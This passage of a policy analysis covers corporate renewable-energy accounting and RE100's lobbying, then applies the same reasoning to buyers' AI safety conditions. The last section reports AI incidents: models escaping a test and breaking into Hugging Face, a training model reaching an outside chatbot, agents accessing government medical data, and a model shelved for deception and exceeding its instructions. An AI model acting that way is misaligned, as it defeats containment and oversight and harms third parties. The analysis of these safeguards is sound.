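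The Princeton test was somewhat unfair to emissions matching because it made companies buy in their own region, while supporters say the method's main advantage is the freedom to buy where grids are dirtier. Brihi, in *Carbon Savings Redefine Impact of Corporate Energy Deals*, estimates for BloombergNEF that a megawatt of contracted renewable capacity avoids four times as much carbon dioxide in Australia as in the United States. The mining company Rio Tinto ranks among the top five buyers for avoided emissions with only 2.7 gigawatts of contracted capacity, while Amazon leads with more than 45.

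Those estimates credit companies for every plant their contracts supported, including any that another customer would have paid for, and emissions matching has the same weakness.

### Microsoft's 2025 figures

Microsoft's figures for the year to June 2025 show how much a company's record can depend on how it is measured. Microsoft announced in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) that it had matched 100 percent of its annual electricity consumption with renewable energy. The figures below come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

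| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 29.8 TWh | 37.0 TWh | +24% |
| Renewable share, without short-term certificates | 78% | 100% | +22 points |
| Scope 2 emissions, location-based | 10.0 million tonnes | 12.0 million tonnes | +21% |
| Scope 2 emissions, market-based | 0.26 million tonnes | 2.71 million tonnes | +945% |
| Total emissions, using market-based scope 2 | 16.7 million tonnes | 21.1 million tonnes | +27% |

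The tenfold rise in market-based emissions largely reflects a change in accounting. In February 2025, Microsoft stopped using unbundled certificates bought on short-term contracts, many of them from existing plants. Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, said the decision "shows up as increasing our reported emissions in the near term", according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Microsoft could have reported much lower emissions by continuing to buy these certificates, which it now believes do little to add new supply.

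The location-based figure is a better guide to the effect of growth. It rose by 21 percent, nearly as fast as electricity use, mainly because Microsoft needed far more power for its data centres. It doesn't reflect any new wind and solar farms that Microsoft's contracts made possible, except to the extent that they make local grids cleaner.

Microsoft's own purchases and generation covered 34.5 TWh, or 93 percent of its consumption. It reached its claimed 100 percent by counting the renewable power already in the grids it uses. Some of the purchases probably don't count under scope 2 rules either, because if the remaining 2.5 TWh accounted for all 2.7 million tonnes, each megawatt-hour would have emitted about 1.1 tonnes, more than a typical coal plant emits per megawatt-hour.

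Location may explain it, since three-quarters of the market-based emissions were in Asia, where Microsoft reported 2.0 million tonnes. In North America it reported only 1,232 tonnes, compared with 6.3 million under the location-based method. Surplus contracts in Texas can help a worldwide annual total reach 100 percent, but they can't cover a data centre in Asia in the market-based accounts.

Microsoft has signed contracts for 40 gigawatts of clean power in 26 countries, of which 19 gigawatts were operating, according to Quartz (2026). S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) ranks Microsoft and Amazon as the world's joint largest corporate buyers. The remaining contracts could add a lot of generation, but Microsoft's electricity use has more than doubled since 2022.

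### The proposal to change the accounting rules

Most companies report emissions under standards from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), and governments increasingly draw on these standards for mandatory disclosure. Under the protocol's 2015 scope 2 guidance, companies should match certificates to their electricity consumption as closely as possible in time and buy them in the same market where they use the electricity. In practice, the certificates need only come from the same year and the same market, which can be as large as the United States and Canada combined.

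GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* proposed two stricter conditions for counting certificates in October 2025. Large companies could count a certificate only against electricity they used in the same hour. The certificate's electricity would also have to be deliverable, meaning that it could plausibly have reached the company's grid. In Europe, the plant would usually have to be in the same wholesale price zone as the buyer.

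The bottling group in the earlier example would lose much of its claim. RE100 lets it cover German consumption with a Spanish wind farm because both countries belong to the same European market. Under the proposal, the wind farm would normally be too far away, although a "legacy clause" for existing contracts might have protected the group's 2021 agreement.

To make the change manageable, GHG Protocol proposed letting companies without hourly meters use standard consumption patterns or divide their annual use by the 8,760 hours in a year. Smaller companies would be exempt. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* said an early analysis suggested that most companies reporting through CDP would qualify for an exemption, but that the rule would still cover the vast majority of electricity use.

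GHG Protocol's main argument was about accuracy. Scope 2 is supposed to describe the power a company buys and uses, and a factory can't run at midnight on solar power from noon unless that power is stored. GHG Protocol acknowledged that annual matching can be cheaper and effective in some places, and that distant contracts can help finance new plants. It wanted companies to report those benefits separately, under rules that another working group is developing and that would also cover emissions matching.

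### What companies said

The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 percent of them, and campaign groups and academics sent 13 percent, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups, while campaign groups and academics were split. The deliverability test did better, with more support than opposition among campaign groups, academics, consultants and government bodies.

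Nellissery and Todea (2026) report in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* that 70 percent of respondents expressed little or no support for hourly matching. They work for a Canadian group that represents renewable-energy buyers and had argued for a gradual change. They say most respondents saw some value in closer matching but worried about cost, paperwork and missing data. The group's own analysis found that hourly matching would raise the cost of PPAs by 98 to 139 percent.

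That estimate is high but not absurd. The $27 premium in the Princeton model would add about 80 percent to California's wholesale price, and the last few percentage points of matching in Ireland more than doubled the cost. But these are the costs of matching every hour. Nellissery and Todea say that annual matching already covers about 40 percent of hours, and suggest interim targets between 40 and 100 percent. The Irish results support targets of this kind, since most of the improvement there was cheap.

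Respondents also disagreed about how corporate buying changes the grid. Many thought that the more companies buy clean power, the more money reaches developers, so a demanding rule could do harm by driving buyers away. Others thought that claims that are easy to make achieve little, however many companies make them, and that rules should direct money to the hours and places where clean power is scarce. Some also wanted to limit claims to newer projects.

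Evidence from the certificate market supports the second view for cheap certificates from old plants, because losing those buyers has almost no effect on the grid. The first view is more convincing for long-term contracts. If a strict rule led a company to drop a PPA for a wind farm that no one else would finance, the grid would become dirtier even though the company's accounts would be more accurate.

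In July 2026 the independent board that oversees GHG Protocol's standards asked its working group to develop several ways of reporting market-based emissions, reflecting these different theories. GHG Protocol had hoped to publish the new standard in late 2027, but Nellissery and Todea expect the next public consultation in the second quarter of that year, which would leave little time to finish the standard.

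### How the measure changes what companies buy

GHG Protocol's summary groups the responses by type of organisation, but some large buyers had already backed one approach or the other. Google announced in 2020 that it would match its consumption with carbon-free power in every hour by 2030, and Microsoft set a similar goal the following year. Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors joined a partnership that promotes emissions matching.

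These preferences fit the companies' interests. Google has spent years arranging its purchases by hour and region, so an hourly rule would give it credit for work its rivals haven't done. Amazon comes first in BloombergNEF's ranking by avoided emissions. A company with many contracts far from its data centres would lose some of its claims under a deliverability test, but could keep them under emissions matching. Smaller companies have reason to prefer annual matching because they can meet it by buying certificates, without hiring anyone to study hourly data.

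The companies have also paid for much of the research. Google helped fund the Princeton study and supported Riepin's work with a grant, while Meta's staff wrote the carbon-matching paper. That doesn't make the results wrong. All three teams published their code, and the Princeton researchers kept editorial control. But each company has supported research that favours its preferred rule, and a coalition that lets its largest members choose how to measure success should expect them to do the same.

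The choice of accounting rule affects what companies buy. Under annual matching, the company in the first table can reach 100 percent by buying more solar power. Hourly matching would push it towards batteries or wind, and emissions matching would push it towards a solar farm in a coal-heavy region. None of these rules requires the company to show that the project would not have gone ahead anyway. Microsoft gave up weak certificates even though its market-based scope 2 emissions rose tenfold, but a company with less money or more pressure to meet a target might have kept them.

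Allowing several reporting methods could make companies' scores easier or harder to judge. If every company had to publish its results under all the methods, readers could see when a good score depended on one generous method. If each company could choose, it would pick the method that made it look best, and scores would be less comparable than they are now.

Climate Group is trying hourly matching with a small group of volunteer companies, while RE100 still calculates its members' renewable percentage annually. Climate Group's *International businesses back new initiative to boost carbon-free power across the world* (2024) announced a pilot of the 24/7 Carbon-Free Coalition with six companies, including Google, AstraZeneca and Vodafone UK. The coalition launched fully in June 2026 with eight companies. Google, AstraZeneca, AirTrunk and Shree Cement had taken part in the pilot, and the new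 members were Unilever, Princeton Digital Group and two companies from the Cathay financial group.

Members promise only to measure and report their hourly matching in at least one market within two years, according to Climate Group's *Global businesses shape “next era of energy”* (2026). They don't have to reach a particular percentage. This is much weaker than RE100's promise, and eight companies are too few to move the electricity market. But most objections to GHG Protocol's proposal were about cost and practicality, and these companies will soon be able to test those objections with figures from their own operations.

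## The coalition as a lobby for electricity-market reform

Companies can only buy the kinds of power that the law lets suppliers sell, so RE100 also lobbies governments. Lobbying could do more for renewable supply than its members' purchases, because a new law opens the market to every customer, including non-members. Whether it has done so yet is hard to establish, since most claims about RE100's influence come from RE100 itself. Its influence is clearest in China, where regulators fixed faults that RE100 had pointed out in their certificates, but that reform changed companies' claims more than the supply of power. South Korea's target of 100 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity by 2030 could add far more generation, but RE100 is only one of many possible reasons for the target.

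### How complaints become policy requests

The lobbying starts with a questionnaire that members answer every year. In the May 2025 results, RE100 reported that 269 members described obstacles to buying renewable power and 229 linked them to particular countries. The most common complaints were high cost or limited supply (145 members) and a lack of ways to buy (112). South Korea drew the most complaints, with 70 of the 183 members operating there reporting obstacles, compared with 20 of 278 in the United States.

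RE100's staff turn these complaints into a global list of six requests, including higher national targets, direct contracts between companies and generators, and certificates that prevent double claims. Staff and a local partner adapt the list to each priority country, then take it to ministers, sometimes with members in the room.

Governments have reasons to listen to RE100. Its members use about a tenth of South Korea's electricity, and many of them sell to foreign companies that want renewable-powered suppliers. *Korean firms' RE100 adrift amid KEPCO's power monopoly* (Nam, 2020) reported that global customers were pressing Korean suppliers to join RE100, and that Sony had warned Japan's government it might move plants abroad unless renewable power became easier to buy. The same week, the Korean company LG Chem announced a power purchase agreement for 140 GWh a year for a factory in China,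 which it could not have signed in South Korea.

RE100's stricter purchasing rules may help its lobbying, even where they do little to increase renewable supply directly. In South Korea, members get 12 percent of their electricity from recognised renewable sources, compared with 83 percent in Europe. RE100 doesn't let them fill the Korean gap with foreign certificates, so a company with a large factory there needs the market to change to keep its pledge, which makes its complaints about the market more credible. Members that can buy plenty of cheap local certificates have much less reason to lobby.

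### South Korea's law on direct contracts

Until 2021, South Korean generators had to sell their power through a central exchange, where the state-controlled utility KEPCO was the only buyer. Mayer Brown's *South Korea Opens Door for Direct PPAs for Renewable Projects* (2022) explains that the law barred generators from contracting directly with customers.

On 4 December 2020, RE100 formally asked the government to allow such contracts, according to Moon's *SK Officially Joins RE100*. But Kim Sung-whan, a member of the ruling party, had already introduced a bill in July to allow them, which the government supported. A similar bill had lapsed with the previous parliament. Eight days before RE100's request, the International Energy Agency had also urged South Korea to open its power market, according to Moon's *International Organizations Request Korea's Power Market Transparency and Direct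 Renewable Energy Transactions*. Even *The rise of South Korea*, by RE100's organiser Climate Group, credits the government's Green New Deal with laying the groundwork.

The pledges of RE100's members probably contributed to the reform, although RE100's request did not start it. In January 2021 the government launched a scheme called K-RE100, which included contracts with KEPCO as an intermediary, according to pv magazine's *South Korea opens its renewable energy market to PPAs* (2021). That June the finance ministry announced that direct contracts would begin in October and would let companies take part in RE100, according to Kwon's *'Electricity Made from Renewable Energy' Direct Transactions Open from October* (2021). These two government actions are better evidence than RE100's own account because they show officials using the pledge to explain the policy. On the day of its request, RE100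 also announced that seven SK group companies had joined. Together they used about 5 percent of the country's electricity.

Opposition politicians had a serious objection to the bill. KEPCO charged more by day than by night, so a company could buy solar power directly by day and return to KEPCO for cheap power at night. KEPCO would lose its most profitable sales, and other customers might have to pay more. A reform that helps corporate buyers can therefore raise costs for households, and a coalition of those buyers has little reason to emphasise this.

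The dispute returned after direct contracts became legal. In 2023 KEPCO introduced a separate tariff for companies with PPAs, with a basic fee 1.5 times the normal one. Companies had to pay the fee twice, once for contracted power and once for the rest. KEPCO shelved the tariff indefinitely after protests from the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry and individual companies, according to *Accelerating Renewable PPAs in South Korea* (2025), a report by the Korean campaign group Solutions for Our Climate. The report does not mention RE100 in its account of this episode. RE100 does claim some credit for an earlier change. Climate Group's *Our work in South Korea* says the government acted on "double charging" in January 2023, after long pressure from RE100.

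In 2025, the government also let storage companies act as intermediaries in PPAs and allowed companies to settle their use monthly instead of hourly. As RE100 had requested, it moved to abolish the 1-megawatt minimum plant size for contracts that don't use the public grid. The minimum remained for contracts that do use the grid, so many small buyers and generators still could not sign one.

These reforms have had a small effect on generation so far. Companies contracted for 1.7 GW through PPAs between 2021 and 2025, according to Solutions for Our Climate. Climate Action Tracker reports that South Korea's 30 GW of wind and solar generated 46 TWh in 2023. At that rate, 1.7 GW would supply about 2.6 TWh a year, or 4 percent of the electricity RE100's members use in the country. Some of those projects might have found another buyer without the reforms. The country's solar boom started before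 direct contracts were legal. Monthly additions rose from 0.17 GW in 2018 to 0.28 GW in 2019, according to Asia Economy's *South Korea's Solar Growth Outpaces the G7*.

Meanwhile, the number of RE100 members reporting obstacles in South Korea rose from 39 to 70 in two years, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 firms participating in RE100 initiative face difficulties* (2026). The rise doesn't mean the law failed, because RE100 also gained members over that period, and a company may discover obstacles only when it tries to buy. But legalising a contract wasn't enough to make it affordable. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, has since sent the government 20 requests of its own, including subsidies for companies that buy directly from generators.

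### The 100-gigawatt target

Lee Jae-myung, who became South Korea's president in June 2025, promised in his inaugural speech to pursue "corporate competitiveness through RE100". That December his climate ministry made 100 GW of renewable capacity by 2030 a priority. Climate Group says its "corporate demand and policy work have translated into" the target.

The timing is consistent with some influence. RE100's head had appeared on Korean television a month before the speech, and its staff wrote to the new president and met his advisers in September. RE100 and an industry group also sent ministers a joint letter in August. However, Global Renewables Alliance's *Private-sector urges Korea to lead APAC renewable energy race* (2025) describes the letter as backing the country's "renewed ambition", so the government had apparently begun to raise its ambitions before the letter arrived.

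RE100 also got much less than it asked for. It wanted renewables to supply at least 33 percent of South Korea's electricity by 2030. The government chose at least 20 percent, according to *South Korea sets 20% renewable power goal for 2030* (Pattanaik, 2026). The previous plan had already aimed for 18.8 percent.

The government had plenty of other reasons to act. South Korea imports nearly all its oil and gas, and the climate minister presented the plan as protection against shocks such as the war in the Middle East, according to PV Tech's *South Korea to almost triple renewable energy capacity to 100GW by 2030*. Chip factories and data centres also need more power. Yi (2026) reported in *Korea to accelerate renewable energy expansion to 100GW by 2030* that the target is part of an industrial strategy with 1 quadrillion won (about $750 billion) of government-led investment over ten years,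 much of it meant to help Korean companies sell solar cells, batteries and low-carbon steel. The minister in charge, Kim Sung-whan, wrote the 2020 bill on direct contracts, so he hardly needed RE100 to persuade him in 2025.

RE100's most important contribution may have been to give politicians a name for the commercial case for renewable power. Lee could present renewable power as something Korean exporters needed, which is easier to defend than asking voters to pay for a climate policy. This kind of influence is real but very hard to measure, and the government might have made the same case without RE100.

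At its recent pace, South Korea will miss its target of 100 GW of renewable capacity by the end of 2030. It had 37 GW in April 2026 and had been adding an average of 1.7 GW every six months, according to a Korea Development Institute finding reported in Sxcoal's *S Korea eyes 236 GW renewable buildout*. At that rate it would have about 53 GW at the end of 2030. Reaching 100 GW would require adding more than 13 GW a year, nearly four times as much. In September 2026 the climate ministry announced plans to redesign the grid for the extra capacity, according to Enerdata's *South Korea plans to accommodate over 100 GW of renewable energy* (2026). Meeting the target will depend heavily on how quickly the grid is redesigned.

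### China's certificates

China began issuing Green Electricity Certificates in 2017, but RE100 worried that two buyers could claim the same benefit. For example, a wind farm could sell certificates to a phone maker, which would report using emissions-free wind power. The wind farm could also earn carbon credits for replacing coal power with the same electricity and sell them to an airline, which would subtract the avoided emissions from those of its flights. The certificates also had no expiry date, so companies could use them many years after the electricity was generated.

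RE100 started discussing China's certificate system with the China Renewable Energy Engineering Institute in 2017 and published an assessment in 2020. In September 2024, China's energy and environment authorities ruled that a project trading certificates could not also apply for carbon credits. Offshore wind and solar thermal plants could choose between the two during a two-year transition, and other projects could no longer enter the carbon-credit market. Certificates would also expire after two years. On 8 May 2025, RE100 and the institute announced that the certificates fully met RE100's criteria, and RE100 dropped the extra checks it had advised buyers to make.

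China's certificate reform is RE100's most convincing case of influence. RE100 had identified specific faults years before regulators fixed them, and a Chinese institute joined in the announcement. But regulators had their own reasons to act. Buyers would have little reason to trust carbon credits that duplicated certificates, and Chinese exporters needed certificates that foreign customers would accept. The published account of the negotiations comes from Climate Group, so it's hard to say whether RE100 caused the reform, sped it up, or advised on changes already under way.

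The reform probably contributed little to China's construction of wind and solar plants. China had 1,653 GW of renewable capacity in June 2024, already well above its 2030 target of 1,200 GW. RE100 members already had 59 percent of their electricity there recognised as renewable before the two sides announced the alignment. The main benefit was to let companies make renewable-energy claims with more confidence.

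Another 2024 rule, which could matter more for supply, stops hydropower plants that opened before 2023 from selling the certificates they receive. In Europe, old dams are a large part of the market. RE100's members had been buying Chinese power from plants that opened, on average, in 2008, so the rule may push some of them towards newer wind and solar plants. RE100 doesn't list this among the faults it identified.

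### Smaller changes elsewhere in Asia

RE100 claims some influence in several other Asian markets. The table combines RE100's May 2025 and May 2026 accounts of these markets, and the supply figures are mostly for 2023.

| | What changed | RE100's part | Other likely reasons | Evidence on supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A new green tariff, RE30, in 2025 | Recommended more ways to buy | Exporters need renewable power | Members were only 5% renewable before the tariff |
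| Thailand | A green tariff from state-run plants in 2025, with another for new plants planned for 2026 | Launched a local campaign in 2025 | Industry ministry wants to help companies buy | Too early to tell |
| Japan | Nothing yet, though officials would consider changing certificates | Asked for capacity to triple by 2035 | Fuel imports cost about 3% of GDP a year | Members' share rose from 25% to 36% in one year |
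| Vietnam | A July 2024 decree allowed direct PPAs | Joined two consultations through a partner coalition | Power demand is growing by 10–12% a year | Six of 158 members had PPAs before the decree |

Vietnam's decree is the change most likely to help new plants get financed, for the same reasons that long-term contracts help elsewhere. But RE100 was one participant in a public consultation, and the figure of six members is only a baseline for measuring the decree's effect. Members in Vietnam already got 58 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, so most of them had evidently found other ways to support their renewable-energy claims.

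Japan's Ministry of the Environment announced in 2018 that it would take part in RE100, the first public body in the world to do so. But a different ministry controls energy policy, and eight years later RE100 is still trying to persuade it to adapt the certificate system to corporate buyers.

### What members lobby for

A coalition's requests carry less weight if its members stay silent or pay other groups to oppose them. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, RE100's joining rules forbid members to lobby for fossil fuels or against renewables, but a member can follow this rule without campaigning for renewables.

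Few large companies campaign for climate policy. In *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Leaders, 2024* (2024), InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found just 41 companies worldwide that met its minimum criteria for leadership on climate policy. Nine were American. Some of the companies new to the list, such as General Mills and the builder Daiwa House, belonged to RE100 at the time. Even if all 41 had been members, they would have made up less than a tenth of the coalition. InfluenceMap did not set out to study RE100, and a company that missed its list was not necessarily lobbying against climate policy.

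The usual problem seems to be that companies stay silent. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *How can companies use their lobbying to drive a net zero future?* describes a "silent majority" of companies in finance, technology, retail and healthcare that have ambitious climate goals but don't use their influence in trade associations. Many of RE100's members come from these industries. If a bank has a renewable target but lets its trade association oppose a renewable-energy law, politicians may reasonably conclude that the target isn't very important to the bank.

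Trade associations can also support RE100's positions. In South Korea, the chamber of commerce opposed KEPCO's tariff, and the Federation of Korean Industries asked for help with direct power purchases. Success on either issue would make power cheaper for their members. Companies probably lobby harder for reforms that lower their own costs than for higher national targets that could raise everyone's bills.

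### The loss of American tax credits

The United States is a good test of buyers' political power because it has the largest corporate market for clean electricity. On 4 July 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that sharply cut federal tax credits for wind and solar. Projects could still qualify for the full credits if they started construction within a year or began operating by the end of 2027.

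Corporate buyers kept signing contracts while Congress debated the cuts. S&P Global analysts Wilson and Lenoir (2025) report that buyers contracted for over 11.5 GW of clean power in roughly five months to the end of June, and that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accounted for more than 76 percent of it. They predicted that the deadlines could set off a construction boom. The record American volumes in 2025 and early 2026 fit that prediction, although growing demand from data centres would explain much of the buying even without the deadlines.

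These purchases don't show how hard the companies lobbied for the credits. A technology company with money and projects ready to build could sign early, collect the benefit and pay more later. Smaller buyers had fewer options, and the number of companies signing American deals halved that year. The largest buyers may therefore have lost less from the cuts than the rest of the coalition, and so had less reason to lobby against them.

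Any lobbying by buyers in Washington failed to save the credits. CEBA's letters to Congress that September were about permits, which matter to any project but don't replace the lost money. Buyers probably had less leverage than in South Korea because the president did not share their goal and the largest companies were unlikely to move their data centres out of the country over it. A pledge gives politicians who already want more renewables another argument, but is unlikely to persuade those who don't.

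The American record supports RE100's emphasis on market access. Texas has no clean-energy quota, but 39 percent of the American capacity under corporate contracts is there. Cheap land, strong wind and plentiful sun explain some of this, and Texan projects also benefited from the federal credits. Still, buyers contracted the most capacity where developers could easily build projects and sell power, the conditions RE100 asks for in Asia.

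### Whether lobbying can make up for weak purchasing

Even a small influence on a large reform may add more generation than many purchase contracts. The expected benefit is:

**Generation added by lobbying = generation the reform adds × increase in the reform's chance of success**

If South Korea reached its 100 GW target instead of the 53 GW implied by the recent pace, it would add about 72 TWh a year, assuming the new plants generated as much per gigawatt as the country's wind and solar did in 2023. That is more than RE100's members use there. If lobbying raised the chance of reaching the target by 5 percentage points, the expected gain would be 3.6 TWh a year. All the PPAs signed in the country's first four years of direct contracts would supply about 2.6 TWh, and some of that isn't additional.

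However, the 5 percentage points are an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero. Almost any lobby could justify itself by claiming credit for a small part of a huge policy. The calculation shows why lobbying is worth trying, but it isn't evidence that RE100 succeeded.

Dated documents would be a better starting point for judging the coalition's influence. Climate Group says South Korea's March 2023 carbon-neutrality plan repeated wording from its recommendations, which anyone with both texts can check. A match would show that officials had read the recommendations, but not that the recommendations had changed their minds. In Climate Group's *Ensuring Sufficient Renewable Energy for Korea's Climate Goals*, RE100 also asked for higher renewable targets in the next national electricity plan. It would be stronger evidence of influence if officials raised those targets between the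 draft and the final plan and cited corporate demand as the reason.

A fair assessment would also count failures. RE100 says it influenced ten priority markets in 2025, but it doesn't compare this with the number of requests that governments rejected. Comparing countries would help too, as long as researchers accounted for RE100's choice of difficult markets, which have more room to improve. Mexico is a possible test because many members operate there, but RE100 didn't plan to begin its policy work there until 2025.

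Finally, researchers would need to find plants that depended on the new rules. In South Korea, on-site solar projects smaller than 1 megawatt are promising candidates because they couldn't sign direct contracts before the latest reform. If lenders had refused to finance them without such contracts, the reform caused that generation. Contracts from the government's trial marketplace for PPAs would be weaker evidence, because the marketplace draws on projects already competing in the state's quota auctions, and many of those projects would probably have found a buyer in the auctions.

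## What AI buyers could demand, and when a demand would change a developer's conduct

A safety demand is worth making only if it changes what a developer does, and the same test applies to a company buying wind power. Many obvious demands would fail this test because leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models before release, and the law now requires some of this. Buyers would be more likely to change a developer's conduct by asking for a specific new measure that covers how it trains and uses its strongest models, including those it doesn't sell. A multi-year contract is probably the best way to secure such a measure. These conclusions are inferences from corporate renewable-energy buying and from what AI developers have done on their own, because no private coalition is known to have made such a demand.

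### The additionality test for a safety condition

The test compares what happens with the buyers' condition and what would have happened without it:

**Effect of a condition = chance the measure is in place with the condition − chance it is in place without it**

Suppose a bank is considering three conditions for its AI supplier. The percentages below are invented and give the chance that each measure will be in place two years from now.

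| Condition | Without the bank | With the bank | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, as the law already requires | 99% | 99% | None |
| Continue the outside testing that the developer does voluntarily | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Let outside testers examine new models before the developer's staff use them | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The first condition is the easiest to meet and achieves nothing. The second has regulatory surplus because it goes beyond what the law requires, but the developer would probably have continued the testing anyway, so the bank can take credit only for making a retreat less likely. The third has the largest effect, even though it fails more often than it succeeds. A coalition that judged itself by the share of its suppliers meeting its conditions, much as RE100 scores its members, would be tempted to choose the first.

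A condition can also make a developer adopt a measure sooner. If a developer would have let outside testers in by 2029 but does so by 2027 because of a contract, the buyers have gained two years of testing.

A full calculation would multiply each effect by how much the measure reduces the risk of harm, because a large effect on a weak measure could easily be worth less than a small effect on a good one. Nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence.

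### What developers already do

OpenAI is a useful baseline because it has described its practices in detail and changed many of them in 2026. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI and other developers promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. OpenAI had already published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to the company's update on its summit promises (OpenAI, 2025).

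California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar commitment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit both. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, security and incident response. A buyer that demanded a written policy from OpenAI on any of these would receive an existing document.

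OpenAI says it also does much that these laws don't require. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they generate during research. Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Before release it publishes test results for its most advanced models, and outside organisations test the most capable ones.

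The next table compares some possible demands with that baseline. The last column is inference.

| Possible demand | OpenAI's position in November 2026 | What a buyer might still add |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework | Published since 2023 and now a legal duty | A promise not to weaken it |
| Outside tests before release | Done for its most capable models | The same tests before staff use a model |
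| Training without internet access | Introduced after an incident in July | A commitment for the length of the contract |
| A fast way to stop a model | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | A time limit for giving the order |
| Safety documentation before major training runs | OpenAI supports the idea and is drafting rules | A deadline and an outside reader |
| Disclosure of incidents | Where OpenAI considers it possible and appropriate | A fixed deadline for telling those affected |

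The time limit matters because a 35-second switch is little help if deciding to use it takes hours. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞.

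Buyers could also make demands about disclosure. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and that the company seemingly waited weeks to tell officials. A hospital group could reasonably ask for notice of such incidents within 72 hours.

Most of the 2026 changes followed OpenAI's own failures and warnings. In July its models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites that incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the most dangerous category for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. After the September incident it paused training and testing of its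 most capable models until 1 October.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest warning against buyers taking credit too easily for a developer's decision. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. In late September, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release over concerns its researchers had raised. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

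Suppose a group of banks had written to OpenAI in August, demanding that it withhold any model that failed its alignment tests. By October the banks could have cited GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that their letter worked. A comparison of OpenAI's conduct before and after the letter would have supported their claim, but the claim would probably have been false.

Buyers also cannot infer much about one developer's baseline from another's. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had just insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but a condition requiring a pause after a serious incident might have been redundant at OpenAI and still have changed another developer's conduct. Buyers would need to compare each supplier with its own past practice, which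 is more work than sending every supplier the same questionnaire.

Even a demand that a developer already meets can keep it from weakening its safety rules later. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework also doesn't depend on the computing-power thresholds in the law, so OpenAI could probably loosen parts of it without breaking any rule. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. That rewrite was meant to tighten them, but a company under commercial pressure could loosen them instead.

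A contract that treated today's measures as a minimum would make it more expensive for a developer to weaken them. It would resemble Meta's deal for an old nuclear plant in Illinois, which may keep existing clean power running without adding any. The contract should still let the developer change the details, because OpenAI is trying to cut its 35-second delay and a buyer wouldn't want to discourage that.

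### Conditions on the product and conditions on the company

Business customers mostly negotiate about the product they receive. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software contracts, lists data retention, ownership of the model's output and protection against copyright claims among the main terms to negotiate. It says the largest AI vendors already offer much of this by default. A safety condition could also apply to the product, by requiring that outside testers examine the model the customer uses or that the model refuse to help with cyberattacks.

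A company-level condition would instead cover how the developer trains, tests and uses all its strongest models, whether or not it sells them. This matters because a developer's models can be dangerous before any customer has access to them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Models at that stage haven't finished the safety training and reviews that a release requires. Some work in very large groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI assigned to a famous mathematics problem. When staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

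A bank could have imposed strict conditions on every OpenAI product it bought and still had no influence over the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the research model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced its safeguards so that the test would reveal what it could do.

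In a similar incident, a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Outside testing would probably be one of a buyer coalition's first demands, and a good condition would also specify how testers must contain the model.

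A developer could easily satisfy its customers while changing little else. For example, a hypothetical developer sells Model A to a bank and keeps the stronger Model B for its own research. The bank requires outside testing, published results and safeguards against dangerous requests.

| | Model A, sold to the bank | Model B, used inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes | No |
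| Published results | Yes | No |
| Safeguards against dangerous requests | Yes | Switched off for some research |
| Access to the developer's source code | No | Yes |
| Covered by the bank's condition | Yes | No |

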